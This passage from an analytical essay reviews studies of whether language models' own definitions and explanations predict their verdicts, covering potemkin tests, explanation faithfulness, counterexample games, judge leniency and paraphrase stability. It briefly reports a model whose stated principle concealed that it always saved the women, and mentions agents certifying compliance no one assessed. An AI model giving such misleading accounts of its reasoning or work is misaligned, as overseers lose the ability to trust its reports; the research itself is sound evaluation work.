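Another objection is that the study has no human baseline, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not have people define the concepts and then do the tasks. To show that people would not fail, they instead offer selected examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The lack of a baseline seriously weakens their claim that the failures are unlike anything people do, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to trust a model's definition. A definition that fails to predict the model's verdicts is a poor guide even if people's definitions have the same flaw.

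The results don't show why the models made mistakes. A model that misclassifies 28% of examples might be following some other standard, like the screening model that reacts to violent words. Or its mistakes might be scattered, in which case its definition could still be the best short description of how it classifies examples.

### A different concept, or no stable concept

Mancoridis and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by asking each model to judge its own examples. The model wrote five true and five false instances of each concept. In a separate conversation, it then judged whether the concept applied to each instance. The incoherence score is the share of instances that the model wrote as true but judged false, or the reverse, doubled so that random judgements score 1.

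This test checks whether a model applies its own concept consistently, not whether that concept matches the human one. A model that takes harm to mean violent words would write a violent message as its example of harm, then judge that message harmful. It would be wrong by human standards but would score 0 because its judgment agrees with its example. A model with no settled concept of harm would often contradict itself.

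The scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In plain percentages, o3-mini disagreed with itself about 2% of the time and GPT-4o 32% of the time. The next table sets these disagreements beside the classification errors, again without doubling. (It leaves out o3-mini and o1-mini, which did not take part in the classification task.)

| Model | Misclassified examples | Disagreed with own examples |
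|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 32% |
| Claude-3.5 | 25% | 31% |
| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 2% |

The researchers conclude that models' misunderstandings come partly from inconsistency. This is plausible for GPT-4o and Claude-3.5. But the other five models misclassified just as many examples while rarely contradicting themselves, and DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest errors in both columns. Inconsistency doesn't obviously explain these models' mistakes. They may have had stable concepts that differed from the human ones or from the labels.

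Low incoherence is only weak evidence of a stable concept. When asked for an example of the sunk cost fallacy, a model can write about someone who sits through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive. Nearly every version of the concept covers that case, so the model will accept its own example whichever version it uses. The test lets models choose their own examples and doesn't steer them towards boundary cases.

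High incoherence is also ambiguous. GPT-4o may have failed to write good rhymes and then correctly judged them to be bad, which suggests that it understood rhyme but had trouble producing it. Claude-3.5 scored 1.04 on game theory, meaning that its judgements contradicted its intentions slightly more than half of the time. It may have had no stable concept of a dominated strategy, but it would have scored about the same if it had built many of the games incorrectly or answered "no" to everything. Checking the examples independently would help to distinguish these explanations.

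### The automatic "lower bound"

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human labels. They gave a model questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. For each question it answered correctly, the model wrote five more on the same concept, answered them, and graded its answers. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had it insert a subtle error into each answer and grade the altered version. The average potemkin rate, again double the raw failure rate, was 0.62, so in about 31% of its grades the model rejected an original answer or accepted an altered one.

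They call this a lower bound on the true rate because when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection must be wrong, and the test misses every wrong answer that the model approves. In their example, Claude answered correctly that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then rejected its own answer.

The argument shows that each such rejection involves a mistake, but not that the mistake is about the concept. Claude may know exactly what a third cousin is and have miscounted the generations. The grading instructions also required the model to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was correct, so a right answer with one careless step should fail.

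It also doesn't follow that the disagreement rate is a lower bound on how often the model gets things wrong. If a share a of answers is wrong, and the grader is independently wrong a share j of the time, the grader rejects an answer or approves it contrary to its true quality at rate j, but the share of answers it rejects is

a(1 − j) + (1 − a)j.

If the model errs 19% of the time at each step (a = j = 19%), it rejects about 31% of its own answers. Each rejection means that at least one of the two steps went wrong, so the rejection rate can be higher than the error rate of either step. The share of cases with an error is therefore at least 31%, but doubling that figure doesn't show that the share is at least 62%.

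The altered answers are also a problem, because the argument about rejections doesn't cover them. A model fails on these by approving them, but people who understand a concept also overlook subtle errors, and some of the alterations may not have made the answer wrong. A model that approved everything would be right about the originals and wrong about the altered versions, and would score exactly 1. Gemini-2.0, which scored 0.86, and Llama-3.3 and Qwen2-VL, which both scored 0.82, may largely have been grading leniently.

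The results also match the incoherence scores poorly. Claude-3.5, which often contradicted itself about its own examples, has the lowest rate in the automatic test (0.36), while o3-mini, the most coherent model, has 0.66. The two tests evidently measure different abilities. It seems safer to treat 0.62 as a rough measure of how badly these models graded their own work than as a minimum for how often they misunderstand concepts.

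### The gap in newer models

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the idea to puzzles that avoid many of these problems. It used ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The models also had to write the rule as a computer program and use it to classify pairs of grids, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid. Software checked most of the answers, which reduced the need for subjective judgement.

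Three proprietary models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84% to 89% of the standard puzzles. Those three and two open-weight models succeeded on all five extra tasks for only 21% to 58% of puzzles. For 50 new puzzles made by hand for the study, the figure was 1% to 8%.

Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tasks would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and compared two ways of asking five more questions. Asking one question of each type exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking the same type five times did so in 20.2%. So varying the task finds failures that repetition misses, though not many more. Most of the models had little time to reason, and the team did not formally test the new puzzles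 on people, but kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues solved it.

The models wrote their definitions as programs, so the researchers could run a model's definition and compare the result with the model's other answers. When the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the two agreed 21.1% of the time, or 17.1% on the new puzzles. Agreement was bound to be low, because a fully correct program could hardly agree with a wrong answer, so the low figure alone doesn't show dramatic self-contradiction. The fact that they sometimes agreed is more informative. A program counted as correct if it passed the puzzle's own examples, and some that passed were probably wrong elsewhere. In those cases, the model may have defined and applied the same slightly mistaken rule.

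The classification results depended heavily on the choice of examples. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 3% of the faulty pairs that the researchers had made by swapping in the answer to a different instance of the puzzle, but 47% of those containing errors that people had made or designed. Human errors often come from a related but wrong reading of the rule, so they are natural boundary cases.

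Newer models also have trouble with ordinary definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot falsified definitions. All the models missed the same 69, most of which left out a detail. In one, a standby element takes over when a failure occurs, but the definition doesn't specify that the failure must be in the primary element. Models sometimes identified the problem in their written reasoning but still accepted the definition.

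Some evidence points in the other direction. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study of AI agents in Minecraft, found that the gap in applying knowledge was shrinking rapidly in frontier models, and that working out which knowledge to look for was becoming the bigger problem.

### Recognising a belief and predicting what follows

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) found a similar gap in reasoning about other people. It compared how well models recognise what someone believes with how well they use that belief. For example, if Anna buys a sealed carton of milk that has gone off, one question asks whether she knows the milk is off, another what she will do at the till, and a third whether it was reasonable for her to pay for it.

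SimpleToM is a set of questions of this type with two possible answers each, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the person's state of mind 99.4% of the time, but it predicted the person's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly only 26.2% of the time. GPT-oss-20B got just 3.1% of the judgements right.

Scores this low suggest that a model is consistently following the wrong rule. For example, it may predict that Anna will return the milk because the milk is spoiled, even though she doesn't know that. Saxena and colleagues saw mistakes in which models relied on what was true instead of what the person knew, but a general preference for one type of answer could also produce low scores.

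When the researchers reminded Llama of the person's state of mind, it predicted behaviour correctly 63.2% of the time, up from 28.9%. So the model could often use the information, but didn't do so unprompted. If the same is true of concepts, showing a model its own definition while it sorts examples might make its sorting fit the definition better. Even with the reminder, though, 63.2% is not far above chance. Worked examples raised the model's accuracy on predictions to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy on judgements to 14.0%, so improving one use of a belief can worsen another.

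The gap also depended heavily on the test. Across the three models, it was 21 to 72 percentage points on SimpleToM but only slightly negative to 8.5 points on OpenToM. On a third test, one model was better at applying beliefs than at recognising them. All three models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### When a model's explanation predicts its behaviour

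The strongest evidence in favour of self-reports comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. If a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of his age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. The researchers checked these predictions against the model's own later answers, so they didn't need human labels that people could dispute.

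The researchers built 7,000 pairs of similar questions from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. A second model, the predictor, saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the new question, and predicted the new answer. It did this once with the tested model's explanation and once without. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

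NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An NSG of 1 means explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made it worse. With Qwen3-32B, for example, explanations raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. They could have added at most 28.8 points and added about 10.3, so the NSG was 36%.

Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the five predictors' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). The table shows six models that span this range. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

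| Model | Without explanation | With explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column highly misleading. In one, GPT-5.2 faced a moral dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to do nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. It had saved the women both times, and nothing in its explanation indicated this. The label is a little too strong for the category as a whole, because a case can qualify even if the predictors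 would have been wrong without the explanation. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

Part of the benefit came from correcting the weaker predictors' errors. Without explanations, the three weaker predictors expected the tested model to change its answer in 30% to 39% of the cases where it didn't. Explanations roughly halved this error. The weaker predictors gained 11 or 12 points of accuracy, while the two stronger ones gained only about 5. An employee who already predicts her company's screening model well should therefore expect less help from its explanations.

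### Does the explanation have to be the model's own?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help a predictor more than another model's do. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a higher NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The advantage held even when the other model was more capable, and the researchers take it as evidence of privileged access.

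The models' own explanations had a consistent but small advantage over those borrowed from another model that had reached the same answer. The borrowed explanations delivered about 88% to 95% of the benefit. Predictors were already right about 72% of the time, so the extra 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG added only about half a point to just over one point of accuracy.

The comparison is also too easy to support a claim of privileged access. The other models were explaining their own answers and had not studied the tested model's, so an observer that had studied those answers might explain the tested model better than it explains itself. Reasoning models may also have drawn on their written reasoning, although the Gemma models, which don't produce any, still had a small advantage.

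The results varied most by subject. The average NSG was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, which are the closest of the seven subjects to judgements of harm. For every Gemma model, the explanations made predictions of its moral choices less accurate, with an NSG of −30.4% for the 12-billion-parameter version. The overall average is therefore a poor reason to trust a model's account of its moral standards.

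Mayne and colleagues also checked whether the models were too inconsistent to predict. They asked two of them the same questions many times and calculated the NSG for an observer who always knew each model's most likely answer. It was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with only 36% and 35% for the models' explanations. Most of what the explanations left out was therefore regular behaviour that a better description could have captured.

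These findings are compatible with the potemkin results, because explaining one verdict is a different task from defining a concept. A screening model might define harm as damage to wellbeing and still explain a particular verdict by saying that the message describes an amputation. A reader would learn more about the model's real standard from a few such explanations than from its definition. But the study only tested how well the explanations predicted answers to very similar questions, and the NSG fell when the researchers allowed more details to differ. A definition of harm has to cover both the surgeon's notes and the letter to the widow, which have almost nothing in common.

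## Counterexamples written by models to test definitions

A tester who doubts a model's definition of harm needs many cases like the surgeon's notes and the letter to the widow, and she may not think of enough herself. Models can write thousands, but she needs to know how many are good and whether she can trust a model to judge them too.

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested models on both tasks. The title refers to a pastime among philosophy students. One player defines a concept, another looks for a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first tries to repair the definition. The method is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*. In it, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying one's debts, and Socrates asks about a man who lends a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad.

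### How the loop works

Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". A model then wrote a counterexample in the form of a realistic situation. A separate model instance revised the definition to deal with it, and the next counterexample targeted the revised version. The revising instance was instructed not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

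In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the counterexamples and the repairs for ten rounds, with six chains for each concept. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The models saw every earlier counterexample and repair in half of the chains and only the current definition in the rest, but this made little difference to the results.

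A counterexample is valid if it shows that a definition is too broad or too narrow. It is invalid if the definition already handles the situation correctly, or if the situation is too confused or unrealistic to test the definition. Opus 4.5 judged all 1,200 counterexamples from its own chains and a sample of 1,800 from the mixed chains. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of Opus's chains, without knowing which round each came from.

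### Poker and make-believe

One chain began with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." Opus's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who plays without enjoying it. Poker is still a game when a particular player hates it. Opus and all five raters accepted the case, though one could reply that most people play poker for fun.

A later counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the repaired definition had presumably excluded by requiring rules. Opus accepted this one too, on the grounds that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all count make-believe as playing a game. The appeal to game theorists is doubtful, since games in game theory have specified players, moves and payoffs. Four of the five raters said that make-believe without rules is not a game, and the fifth said that it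 plausibly is one.

A counterexample works only if the definition gives a certain answer and that answer is wrong. The raters who rejected make-believe disputed the second condition. In another chain, the dispute was over the first. The definition required neighbours to live in close proximity, and the counterexample described a rural family whose nearest neighbour was two miles away. Opus and the raters rejected it because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

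People sometimes disagree about both claims. One definition of "accuse" involved saying that someone did something wrong, and the counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought the mother was accusing the child, as the definition implies, and a fifth found the definition ambiguous.

### What a model's verdict on a counterexample is worth

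The raters accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Comparing Opus with each of the five raters on each case gives 300 pairs of verdicts. Opus and the rater disagreed in 108 of these, and in 96 of the 108 it was Opus that accepted the counterexample. The remaining numbers follow by arithmetic:

| | Rater accepted | Rater rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 |
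| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 |

A rater agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample (108 out of 120), but only 47% of the time when it accepted one (84 out of 180). So a tester could let Opus throw out bad counterexamples but would need to check the ones it keeps.

The raters often disagreed with each other as well. Drucker and Mahowald measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

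κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two of the raters agreed on 78% of cases. Because both rejected most counterexamples, they would have agreed on about 67% by chance, and their kappa was .34. The ten pairs of raters had kappas from .10 to .38. Drucker and Mahowald call this agreement "fair-to-moderate", though the usual labels for these values are slight to fair.

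Opus agreed with individual raters slightly better than the raters agreed with one another (average kappa of .33, compared with .27 between pairs of raters), even though it accepted almost twice as many counterexamples. A tester who measured only agreement would have missed this leniency.

Other studies have found similar biases. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, all five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were much better at spotting falsified definitions than at recognising correct ones. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students, and recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. In all three studies, the models may have been too ready to agree that something was wrong, although the tasks are too different to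 show a general tendency.

If a tester knows how lenient a judge is, she can correct for it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample to estimate q₁, the judge's accuracy on valid items, and q₀, its accuracy on invalid ones. If a share θ of all items is valid, the judge should accept a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives the corrected figure. Treating the raters' verdicts as correct, Opus's q₁ was 84/96, or 88%, and its q₀ was 108/204, or 53%. With these error rates, it would accept 47% of counterexamples even if none were valid.

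But late in the mixed chains, Opus accepted only 9%. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the 60 rated cases would give a negative number of valid counterexamples, so Opus's error rates must have been different there. Human labels from the first few rounds therefore can't be used to correct verdicts from much later ones. Drucker and Mahowald suggest reading Opus's acceptance rates as upper bounds on what people would accept. That seems right for the early rounds, but nobody rated counterexamples from the later ones.

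### Diminishing returns

Opus rated 69% of the first counterexamples in its own chains as valid. The share fell to 42–50% over the next two rounds and to 17–30% in the last five. In the mixed chains, validity fell from 48% to 9% over 50 rounds, while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose modestly over the first two rounds and then levelled off.

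Validity seems more likely to have fallen because the models were running out of good counterexamples than because the definitions had improved and had fewer faults to find, since the accuracy ratings stopped rising long before validity stopped falling. But Opus rated accuracy on a five-point scale that could miss small improvements, so the definitions may still have been getting better. Drucker and Mahowald also didn't have people play the same game, so the results don't show that people would keep improving their definitions for longer.

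An invalid counterexample can make a definition worse if a model then revises it to fix a fault that isn't there. The later definitions resembled lists of special cases, despite the instruction not to list exceptions. Some revisions also reversed earlier ones. In Opus's chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understands principles was added and removed about four times in ten rounds. By contrast, almost every chain for "forgive" included giving up resentment.

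Some concepts were also easier to find counterexamples to than others. Opus judged 55% of its counterexamples to "neighbour" valid but only 12% of those to "mistake", and the differences between concepts were fairly consistent across separate chains. The starting definition of "mistake" may have been better, or its faults harder to find, so the gap doesn't mean that Opus understood mistakes better than neighbours. Drucker and Mahowald add that philosophers have written a lot about lying, consent and knowledge, so models may have picked up good definitions of those from their training text.

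### Cases on which people disagree

People who aren't philosophers have disagreements like the raters' too. Hampton (2020) notes in *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* that no authority can settle whether an avocado is a fruit or whether trampolining is a sport. People disagree about such cases and may change their minds from one week to the next.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half the participants answered questions about animals and half about American politicians. Everyone saw each question twice, and they gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not answering at random. Their answers still fell into distinct groups, and the researchers estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning.

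For most questions, the participants expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, whatever the real share was. So a tester's feeling that a case is clear is poor evidence that other people see it the same way. Marti and colleagues also cite evidence that philosophers judge "knowledge" differently from other people. That is a reason for caution about The Counterexample Game, which included the verb "know" and drew its raters from philosophy and linguistics.

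If people disagree about a case, a model's verdict on it can't show that the model has misunderstood the human concept. It can still contradict the model's own definition. Suppose a model defines a game as "an activity with fixed rules, done for fun", and a tester then asks it about four cases:

| Case | Definition implies | Model's verdict | People's verdict | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
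| A professional who hates playing poker | Not a game | Game | Game | The definition is wrong about a sound verdict |
| Make-believe without rules | Not a game | Game | Divided | The definition is wrong about the model's verdict, which may or may not be sound |
| Filling in tax returns for fun | Game | Game | Not a game | The definition correctly predicts an odd verdict |
| A jigsaw puzzle | Unclear | Game | Divided | Nothing, because the definition is too vague |

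The make-believe case is as useful as the poker case for testing the self-report, but it can't show whether the model shares the human concept. A tester who discarded every disputed case would lose this test of the self-report.

People also contradict themselves in this way. Hampton describes an experiment he ran with Alessia Passanisi, in which students rated how typical examples were of categories such as sport, and how important features were for belonging to those categories. Students who had similar ideas about the examples were no more likely than others to have similar ideas about the features, although the differences between students on both ratings were stable over a week or two. He also cites a survey in which many scientists who study behaviour classified examples in ways that contradicted their own views of what defines behaviour.

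### Who should write the cases

To write boundary cases for its own definition reliably, a model has to predict where its verdict changes. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models are bad at this. They used simple predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. They asked each model for a prediction on every combination of features, which showed exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that its own answer would flip, and checked the altered case in a new conversation.

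On the income questions, the seven models' changes flipped the answer 97% of the time, but they were usually much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 overshot even more on house prices. When it had to turn a cheap house into one worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house the test allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on income fell to 36%, because most of the changes were now too small. Across all the tests, the models found the smallest effective change only 15% of the time, even when asked for it.

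The study used 2025 models on simple tasks and didn't test whether a different model would find the boundary more accurately. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also gives little reason to rely on a model's own account of what would change its behaviour. It looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help five observer models predict what the Qwen models would do in altered cases. After training, the explanations became confident and specific but were often wrong, and they helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones.

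Another way to find boundary cases is to look for requests on which many models disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three models write more than 400,000 requests that pit one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph for the board promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers collected answers from twelve models and scored from 0 to 6 how far each answer favoured each value. The scores were spread widely enough to show substantial disagreement on more than 70,000 requests.

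Selecting cases where models disagree, unlike targeted writing, doesn't require a tester to suspect a particular rival concept. But it can't find a mistake that all the models share. If twelve screening models all reacted to violent words, they would agree about the surgeon's notes, and the case would not be selected. This method also tends to select cases that divide people, which are good for catching contradictions but poor for catching misunderstandings.

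*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, instead keeps an example only if at least four of five models give it the same label, safe or unsafe. This makes the labels more consistent, but it removes contested cases and keeps any mistake that four models share. People also checked a sample, which could catch some of those mistakes. *Co-DETECT* (2025) gives people a larger role. Models suggest edge cases for a codebook (the written instructions for labelling a set of texts), and a human expert decides which to include.

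### Testing a model's own definition

Drucker and Mahowald asked whether models could improve definitions that a person had written. They didn't ask a model to define a concept and then check whether its verdicts fitted its definition. A tester who wants to do that has to change the method in several ways.

The first change is to leave out the repairs, because once a model has revised a definition, the next counterexample tests the revision and not the self-report. It would be better to keep the definition fixed and have several models test it separately, some looking for cases where it is too broad and others for cases where it is too narrow. This also makes use of the early rounds, when counterexamples were most often valid. The success rate would probably be lower than 69%, though, because the study's starting definitions were deliberately simple and a current model's definition of "game"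 would probably have fewer obvious counterexamples.

Next, someone has to decide what the definition implies about each case, without seeing the model's verdict. This is easier than deciding whether make-believe is really a game, because the person only has to judge whether it has fixed rules and whether the children do it for fun. Even so, written standards leave room for disagreement. Zhang and colleagues gave three models OpenAI's published rules for its models and asked whether 5,000 answers complied. Any two models agreed on only 68% to 77% of the answers, mostly because they interpreted the rules differently. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 found no falsehoods in the answer, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because of the omissions. The tester should set aside cases where careful readers can't agree on what the definition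 implies, and count them separately as evidence that the definition is vague.

The tested model then classifies each case in a new conversation that doesn't include its definition, so that it can't adjust its verdict to fit. It should classify each case several times, to allow for random errors. A case on which the model keeps contradicting its definition is a counterexample to the self-report, whatever people think of the case. The tester needs a panel of people only if she also wants to know whether the model's concept matches theirs. If she uses one, she should report how far the panel agreed.

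If she asks the model to revise its definition afterwards, she should test the revision on new cases. The model could account for every counterexample she had shown it by simply listing them as exceptions, for instance by defining harm as damage to someone's wellbeing, "except for surgery, dentistry and contact sports". She couldn't use that revision to predict how the model will classify a new case, such as a tattoo.

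## The same question asked in different words

Before a tester compares a model's definition of harm with its verdicts, she needs to know that the verdicts stay the same when the question is reworded. Suppose the screening model flags the surgeon's notes when she asks "Is this message harmful?" but not when she asks "Does this message count as harmful?" Any definition clear enough to settle whether the notes are harmful will then agree with one verdict and contradict the other. A paraphrase test measures how often rewording the question changes the verdict.

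### Running the test

The tester starts with a set of messages and a question about them. She writes several rewordings that keep the question's meaning, and has someone else check that they do. She then asks the model each version about each message, starting a new conversation every time because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. She counts how often the answer for the same message changes with the wording.

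Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, automated most of this for questions about facts and mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question, and the researchers discarded rewrites that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining rewrite asked for the same information as the original, and a smaller model checked that the two versions implied each other. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing.

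The researchers tested 13 models on the rewritten questions. Average accuracy usually changed by five percentage points or less, but many individual answers changed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5 got 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% right when the researchers took its most common result across all wordings. Between these two results, its grade changed on 21.8% of the questions. The possible grades were correct, incorrect and not attempted, and at most 15.9% of the questions (9.1% plus 6.8%) could have changed to or from correct. The other changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

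Across all the models and question sets, up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test with six versions of each multiple-choice question. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of the questions.

### Why the test needs a baseline

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. If a model answers "yes" with probability p, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For a model that says "yes" 90% of the time, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. So if a tester rewords a question and 18% of the answers change, this randomness alone could explain the result.

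Asking a question more times makes conflicting answers more likely. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time would, if asked six times, give both answers in 47% of cases (1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶). So tests that use different numbers of rewordings are not directly comparable.

To measure the baseline, the tester asks each wording many times. Suppose a rewording changes the probability of "yes" from p to q. If she takes one answer from each wording, they will differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two wordings' own baselines leaves

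p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

If the rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 70%, answers to the two versions differ 34% of the time. The baselines are 18% for the original and 42% for the reworded version, which average 30%, so a 20-point change in the model's answers adds only 4 points of disagreement. A tester who had measured only the 42% baseline might have concluded that rewording made the model more consistent, because 34% is lower than 42%. Comparing the share of "yes" answers directly shows the change more clearly.

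Researchers can avoid most of the randomness by having the model always give its most probable answer, as Faghih and colleagues did. But this exaggerates small differences in probability. If "yes" has a probability of 51% and "no" has 49%, the model will always answer "yes", and a rewording that reverses those figures will make it always answer "no". Counting changed answers therefore can't distinguish a tiny effect of wording from a large one.

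### Sorting rules into two kinds

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) applied the paraphrase test to a single concept, whether a fixed check can settle a condition in a rule. A few lines of code can settle whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is adequate. An AI agent that mistakes the second kind of condition for the first may certify that it has complied with a rule when nobody has assessed whether it did.

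Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) read a definition of "decidable" and "judgment" conditions and labelled each condition as one or the other. The models didn't write the definition, so this tests how they apply the concept rather than their self-reports about it.

Pairs of models agreed almost perfectly on clear items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. Kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers. GPT-4o labeled 41 of these conditions decidable, while Llama labeled 145.

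The lowest kappa, 0.20, makes GPT-4o and Llama look as if they disagreed more than they did. All but two of GPT-4o's 41 conditions were also among Llama's 145, and with totals so far apart, their kappa could not have been higher than about 0.23. GPT-4o seems to have had a stricter version of much the same concept.

Rhodes then reworded the conditions to see whether each model would contradict itself. The borderline items were those the models had disagreed on, and the control items were those they had all agreed on. In one version of the test, another model wrote and checked the paraphrases. In the other, fixed templates put neutral phrases around the condition, with no model involved. The table shows how often each model changed its label.

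| Model | Paraphrases, borderline | Paraphrases, control | Templates, borderline | Templates, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

Opus was clearly less stable on borderline items than on controls, with both templates and paraphrases. GPT-4o was clearly less stable only with templates, and Sonnet only with paraphrases. For Llama, the figures don't support Rhodes's claim that every model became unstable under at least one kind of rewording. Llama's difference under paraphrases is small enough to be chance, and with templates it changed more control labels than borderline ones. Rhodes also concedes that Llama showed little instability of this kind.

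As a partial baseline, Rhodes gave the models the identical questions again months later. GPT-4o repeated 97.2% of its labels, Opus 99.0% and Llama 99.4%. These figures include the easy items, but even if all of GPT-4o's changes had been on contested items, it would have changed fewer than 10% of its labels on those items.

But a model has more chances to change its answer across a set of rewordings than in a single re-run. In the worst case, with five chances at 9% each, it would contradict itself on about 38% of items, not far below GPT-4o's actual rate of 44%. For Opus, the worst case is about 16%, half its actual rate. This is unlikely, but Rhodes could have ruled it out by repeating the identical question several times on the borderline items.

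### Error or reasonable uncertainty?

Some of these conditions may be unclear, and if so, changing the label is not a mistake, just as it is not a mistake to change one's mind about whether an avocado is a fruit. Rhodes argues that the models were wrong because they answered confidently, tended toward opposite answers, disagreed mainly on borderline items and gave the opposite answer when the question was reworded.

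The confident answers are weak evidence because the instructions forbade hedging, so an unsure model had to guess, and its guess would look as confident as any other answer. The disagreement was mostly about borderline items, but this doesn't strengthen the evidence, since people also agree on clear cases and disagree on unclear ones. A strict reader and a lenient reader would also lean in opposite directions without either being confused.

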